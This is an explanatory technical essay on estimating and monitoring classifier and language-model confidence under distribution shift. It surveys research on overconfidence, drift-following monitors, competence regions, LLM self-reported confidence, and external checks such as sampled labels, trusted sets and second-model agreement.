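*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, almost always give high confidence far from their training data. These networks are made of linear pieces, and far enough out in any direction a single piece applies, so the gap between the two largest logits usually keeps growing. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks trained on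 the same data can differ widely in how confident they are about the same unfamiliar input. Outside the training data, $C_t$ can therefore depend partly on the random seed.

Designers can force a model's confidence down far from its training data. Hein and colleagues do this through training, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) does it by adding a class that dominates far from the data. In the example, the two answers could have logits of $1.5x$ and $-1.5x$, which give the confidence above. A third answer, "neither", could have a logit of $x^2 - 8$. Confidence would barely change for $x$ between −2 and 2, but the model would answer "neither" once $|x|$ exceeded about 3.7.

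This fixes the case of $x = 1{,}000$ because the designers have added the assumption that the classifier is unreliable far from its training data. It doesn't help with errors closer to that data. If a worn sensor reads 1.5 when the true value is −0.5, the classifier gives the wrong answer with 98.9% confidence.

### When the check learns from the same data

A developer could instead train a separate estimator to predict the classifier's errors, as Amoukou and colleagues do. This estimator learns from true labels, so it isn't circular by definition. But its labels cover the same range of inputs as the classifier's. In the example, the error rate falls from 50% at 0 to 5% at 1 and 0.25% at 2. An estimator that fits a smooth curve to these rates will predict almost no errors at 10, so the same shift makes both it and the classifier unreliable.

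Features can fail in the same way. Suppose each input has two coordinates, and only the first affects the labels in the training set. A network could learn the single feature $h(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50) then have the same feature value, and every monitor that uses only this feature must give them the same score. Li and colleagues found this feature collapse when their network gave dogs almost the same features as cats.

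The usual remedy is a two-sided Lipschitz constraint, which ties distances between features to distances between inputs:

$$K_L \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\leq\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\leq\; K_U \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower bound prevents collapse. With $K_L = 0.1$, the features of (1, 0) and (1, 50) must be at least 5 apart. The upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

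Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both properties with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch distances. They apply it to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most $k < 1$, the full layer multiplies every distance by a factor between $1-k$ and $1+k$. Ten such layers with $k = 0.1$ keep distances between 0.35 and 2.6 times their original size.

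Mukhoti and colleagues then fitted a normal distribution to the features of each class and treated low density as a sign of an unfamiliar input. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, this detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for a score based on an ordinary network's softmax probabilities. For images from CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.913 and 0.894.

The same method was much worse at catching errors. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested how well it separated errors from correct answers. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC was 0.673, compared with 0.782 for the softmax score. In simulated driving scenes with changing light and weather, it scored 0.467, which is below chance, compared with 0.854 for softmax. Another method with the same constraint computes uncertainty from the network's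 predictions instead of the density of its features. It scored 0.833 on the corrupted images and 0.853 in the driving scenes.

Postels and colleagues also found that a stronger constraint did not reliably improve either OOD detection or error detection. They suspect the problem is that the constraint uses the ordinary distance between pixel values, which has little to do with what a picture shows. Moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change more pixel values than adding a pedestrian to it. A network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features also cannot satisfy the lower bound for every pair of possible inputs, because the smaller space does not have room to keep them all apart.

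### When the reference follows the traffic

Monitoring can also become circular over time. Normal traffic changes, and an old reference causes false alarms, so developers often recalibrate a monitor on recent data. If they don't check that the recent data are acceptable, the monitor can start treating the drift it should report as normal.

Suppose a monitor sets its threshold every week to flag the top 5% of the previous week's scores. The scores follow a normal distribution whose average rises by 0.05 standard deviations a week. Each week the monitor flags about 5.5% of inputs, and the excess over 5% looks like noise. After a year the average has risen by 2.6 standard deviations, and the original threshold would flag 83% of inputs.

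*Q-TRACE* (2026) handles this problem by using both kinds of reference. It detects attacks on quantum key distribution, a way of exchanging encryption keys with pulses of light. One set of tests compares recent measurements with the 48 time windows just before them, so a constant mismatch cancels out and slow, harmless changes in the equipment have little effect. An attack that builds up slowly enough can also evade these tests. Other tests compare recent measurements with those taken when the equipment was first set up, and they eventually catch the slow attack. They are less sensitive to sudden attacks, though, because harmless changes since setup add up and affect the comparison.

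Even a monitor that eventually detects drift may do so too late. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied simulated walking robots whose velocity sensors gradually became inaccurate. A learned model predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and alarms compared its prediction errors with a fixed baseline from before the drift. Below a certain rate of drift, the alarms almost never went off, because the extra error stayed within normal variation. At one faster rate, a one-legged robot fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no alarm went off.

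Resetting a probe's threshold after a model update need not be circular, because developers can use stored prompts they know are benign. They don't know which prompts in recent traffic are benign. If attacks have become more common, a threshold set to flag 1% of this month's prompts will let more attacks through.

### How accurate competence regions are under shift

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, tested whether classifiers are in fact competent in their "competence regions". They ran 2,592 experiments, combining nine image classifiers, nine scores and 32 tasks. In each task, a classifier learned from several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, and then had to label a kind it had never seen, such as cartoons of the same objects.

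Each score $s(x)$ was meant to be higher where the classifier was less competent, and the competence region was the set of inputs with $s(x) \leq \alpha$. Müller and colleagues set $\alpha$ at the 95% quantile of the scores on normal images, so 95% of normal images fell inside the region. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on the new images inside the region. The table gives median results for two of the scores, the distance to nearby training images in feature space and softmax confidence. Accuracy is given as the difference, in percentage points, from the classifier's accuracy on all normal images.

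| Image collection | Accepted, nearest-neighbor distance | Accuracy compared with normal | Accepted, softmax | Accuracy compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 66% | 0 | 84% | −4 |
| OfficeHome | 82% | −13 | 84% | −12 |
| VLCS | 87% | −9 | 93% | −10 |
| TerraIncognita | 37% | −8 | 85% | −38 |
| DomainNet | 85% | −6 | 94% | −8 |
| SVIRO | 28% | 0 | 60% | 0 |

With nearest-neighbor distance, rejecting the inputs outside the region raised accuracy on the new images by 2 to 32 points, depending on the collection. But the classifiers recovered their normal accuracy on only two of the six collections, and on one of those the distance score accepted barely a quarter of the images. The worst softmax result was on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at different locations. Softmax accepted 85% of the photographs from a new location, and accuracy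 on those was 38 points below normal.

A stricter threshold generally gave higher accuracy on fewer images, so the scores ranked the new images in a useful order. But accuracy at a given score was often much lower than on normal images. A developer who wants to trade coverage for accuracy therefore needs to measure how accuracy changes with the threshold on the new images, which requires labels for them.

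Müller and colleagues tried to choose a better threshold without such labels. Using labeled normal images, they learned how the probability of an error depends on the score, then accepted only inputs whose estimated probability of error was no higher than the classifier's normal error rate. With a score that combines features and logits, accuracy on the accepted images was at least normal for most tasks, but the method accepted few images. It accepted more with a score based only on logits, but accuracy was then often below normal. Accuracy still dropped well below normal on a few kinds of image, where the learned relationship no longer held.

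### What language models report about their own answers

A language model can write out a confidence score, which a developer can use as $c(x)$. Evidence on how well this works varies widely.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. On factual questions, its average stated confidence was 98.8%, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.471, slightly worse than chance. They also collected 3,019 short answers to which the model had assigned at least 80% confidence, and 2,161 were wrong, so the error rate inside $C_{0.8}$ was 72%. The grading required an exact match after minor cleanup, so it may have rejected some correct answers, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

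Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, had 13 models write two solutions to each problem, choose the better one and state their confidence in the choice. Over 17,420 choices, average confidence was only 0.005 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for right choices than for wrong ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, it was higher for wrong choices. Most of the models were small and are now old. A choice counted as right if a majority of three other language models preferred the same solution, which is a noisy standard when both solutions are correct or both are wrong.

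One of these models, JiuZhang3.0-7B, had the lowest average calibration error in a comparison of six. On 44% of its choices, its confidence averaged about 98.5%, but only 58% of those choices matched the judges'. Most of its other choices had a confidence of about 50% and matched the judges' about half the time. The average therefore understated the error on the high-confidence choices, which are the ones a developer would rely on.

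Asking a model to check its answer may not help. In the P(True) method, the model answers, then judges whether its answer is correct, and the probability it gives to "correct" is used as its confidence. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) tested this with three models on questions about Wikipedia tables and found AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61. With five models on a harder set of tables, AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.77. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

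Voss's results also show the limits of recalibration. Llama answered 69% of the Wikipedia questions correctly, but its stated confidence averaged 98.5%. Learning a correction from labeled answers cut the calibration error from 0.315 to 0.029, but the AUROC stayed at 0.518 because a correction that only rescales the numbers can't change which answers rank highest. If a model's stated confidence is almost always 99%, recalibration can lower it to an accurate 69%, but the developer still can't tell which answers to accept.

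Results for newer small models are more favorable. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared seven self-evaluation methods on five models and three sets of questions. The best method for each model and question set had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.74, and larger models had no clear advantage. Ministral-3-3B answered 19% of medical exam questions correctly but reached an AUROC of 0.74, while GPT-4.1 answered about 45% correctly and reached 0.66.

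An AUROC of 0.74 is useful, though a wrong answer still ranks above a right one in about a quarter of pairs. The best method also varied, and Kapikiran and colleagues chose it using the same labels they used to score it, so the favorable result depends on having labels to choose a method. A developer who picked P(True) for GPT-OSS-120B without labels would have had an AUROC of about 0.5 on all three sets.

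The strongest results come from *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models on trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are imprecise because the test used only 99 questions, of which the models got nine and eight wrong, respectively. They are still far enough above chance to show that stated confidence can be informative.

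Even here, $C_t$ depended on the wording of the request for a confidence score. When Meyer and colleagues changed only that wording and kept the answers fixed, the scores of 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A developer who changes the prompt needs to measure the error rate again.

### The check that makes self-reference harmless

The best reply to the circularity argument is that developers can choose a region by any method, even an arbitrary one, if they then measure the error rate inside it with outside labels. Suppose they fix the threshold, draw 300 random inputs that pass it, and find that the model answered all 300 correctly. They can be 95% confident that the error rate in the region is below 1%. They need to fix the threshold before seeing these labels, because a search through many thresholds could turn up one that had no errors by luck.

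This reply is right, but only for inputs like those in the sample. The one-number classifier had an error rate of 1.5% among accepted inputs, all of which had $|x|$ between 1 and 2. Suppose that in deployment a fifth of the accepted inputs are near 10, where the classifier is wrong half the time. The error rate rises to $0.8 \times 1.5\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 11.2\%$, while the average confidence of accepted inputs rises from 98.5% to 98.8%.

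The check also stops applying if the right answers change while the inputs stay the same. Garg and colleagues proved that, without new labels, developers can estimate the error rate only by making an assumption about the shift. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) likewise points out that calibrated predictions are not guaranteed to stay calibrated, so its method keeps comparing predictions with actual outcomes.

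*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that allows for some change in the data. It starts from conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to build a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. If the inputs shift mildly, the method gives more weight to the old examples that resemble the new ones. It then uses labels to test whether the reweighted examples still predict how large the errors will be.

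Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive, the training data includes many similar patients, so reweighting is enough. If the patients are much older than any in that data, there are no suitable examples to reweight, and the alarm goes off. It also goes off if a new microbe makes sepsis more common in children, because the inputs look normal but the outcomes don't match.

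The monitor in *What Changed?* (2026) measures how much the inputs have changed and how much the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. When the old and new inputs barely overlap, there are few similar inputs to compare, so the second measure is bound to be small even if the relationship has changed. The monitor then reports "incomparable" instead of "no change", so developers know to collect data or set a new reference. "Incomparable" would be the right output for the classifier at $x = 1{,}000$.

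The alarm in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) continuously tests whether a model's calibration has changed, and it stays valid however often developers look at it. But it can miss a brief failure, is not very sensitive just after monitoring starts, and also goes off if calibration improves.

### What to borrow from outside the model

**Sampled labels** provide the most direct evidence, but they have to come from inside the region. If human reviewers see only low-confidence answers, their labels don't measure the error rate in $C_t$. Reviewers also need a random sample of accepted answers, which is slow and expensive to label when checking an answer requires an expert. A sample can also miss rare failures, as in an audit for changed behavior.

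**A trusted set** reuses labels that people have already checked. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends a version of this for automated laboratories, where an algorithm chooses each experiment. It argues that the algorithm's confidence can't reveal instrument drift, so researchers should regularly measure stable reference materials between real samples. If a reference reading is off, they should stop, set aside all measurements since the last good check, recalibrate, and measure the references again. Developers can do much the same by mixing questions with known answers into a model's traffic. A wrong answer shows that something in the system has changed. But because the set contains only old kinds of question, correct answers don't show that the model can handle new ones.

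A second model can check every answer without waiting for people, but it helps only where it doesn't make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions, and an alarm goes off whenever a second model gives a different answer. If the second model repeats a tenth of the first one's wrong answers, the alarm misses errors on 1% of all questions. If it repeats half of them, the alarm misses errors on 5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make similar errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Agreement between two leading models may therefore be weaker evidence that an answer is right than it seems.

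Repeated answers from one model are even less independent, but they can still be informative. In the test of Apple's model, agreement among five samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on math problems, much better than stated confidence. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, agreement among three extra samples did about as well, at 0.765 and 0.790, but was worse than stated confidence. Sampling reveals when a model is guessing, but a model with a mistaken belief can give the same wrong answer every time. In the Meyer study, all three samples repeated four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

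**A specification** is a rule that people write without consulting the model's outputs. For the one-number classifier, it could be "reject any reading outside −2 to 2", which rules out 10 and 1,000. Other examples are the limits on an aircraft's approach in the landing system by Dario and colleagues and the tests a program has to pass before anyone uses it. A specification needs no labels in deployment and works equally well when the model is confidently wrong. But it covers only the failures its writers anticipated, so the worn sensor's reading of 1.5 instead of −0.5 would still pass.
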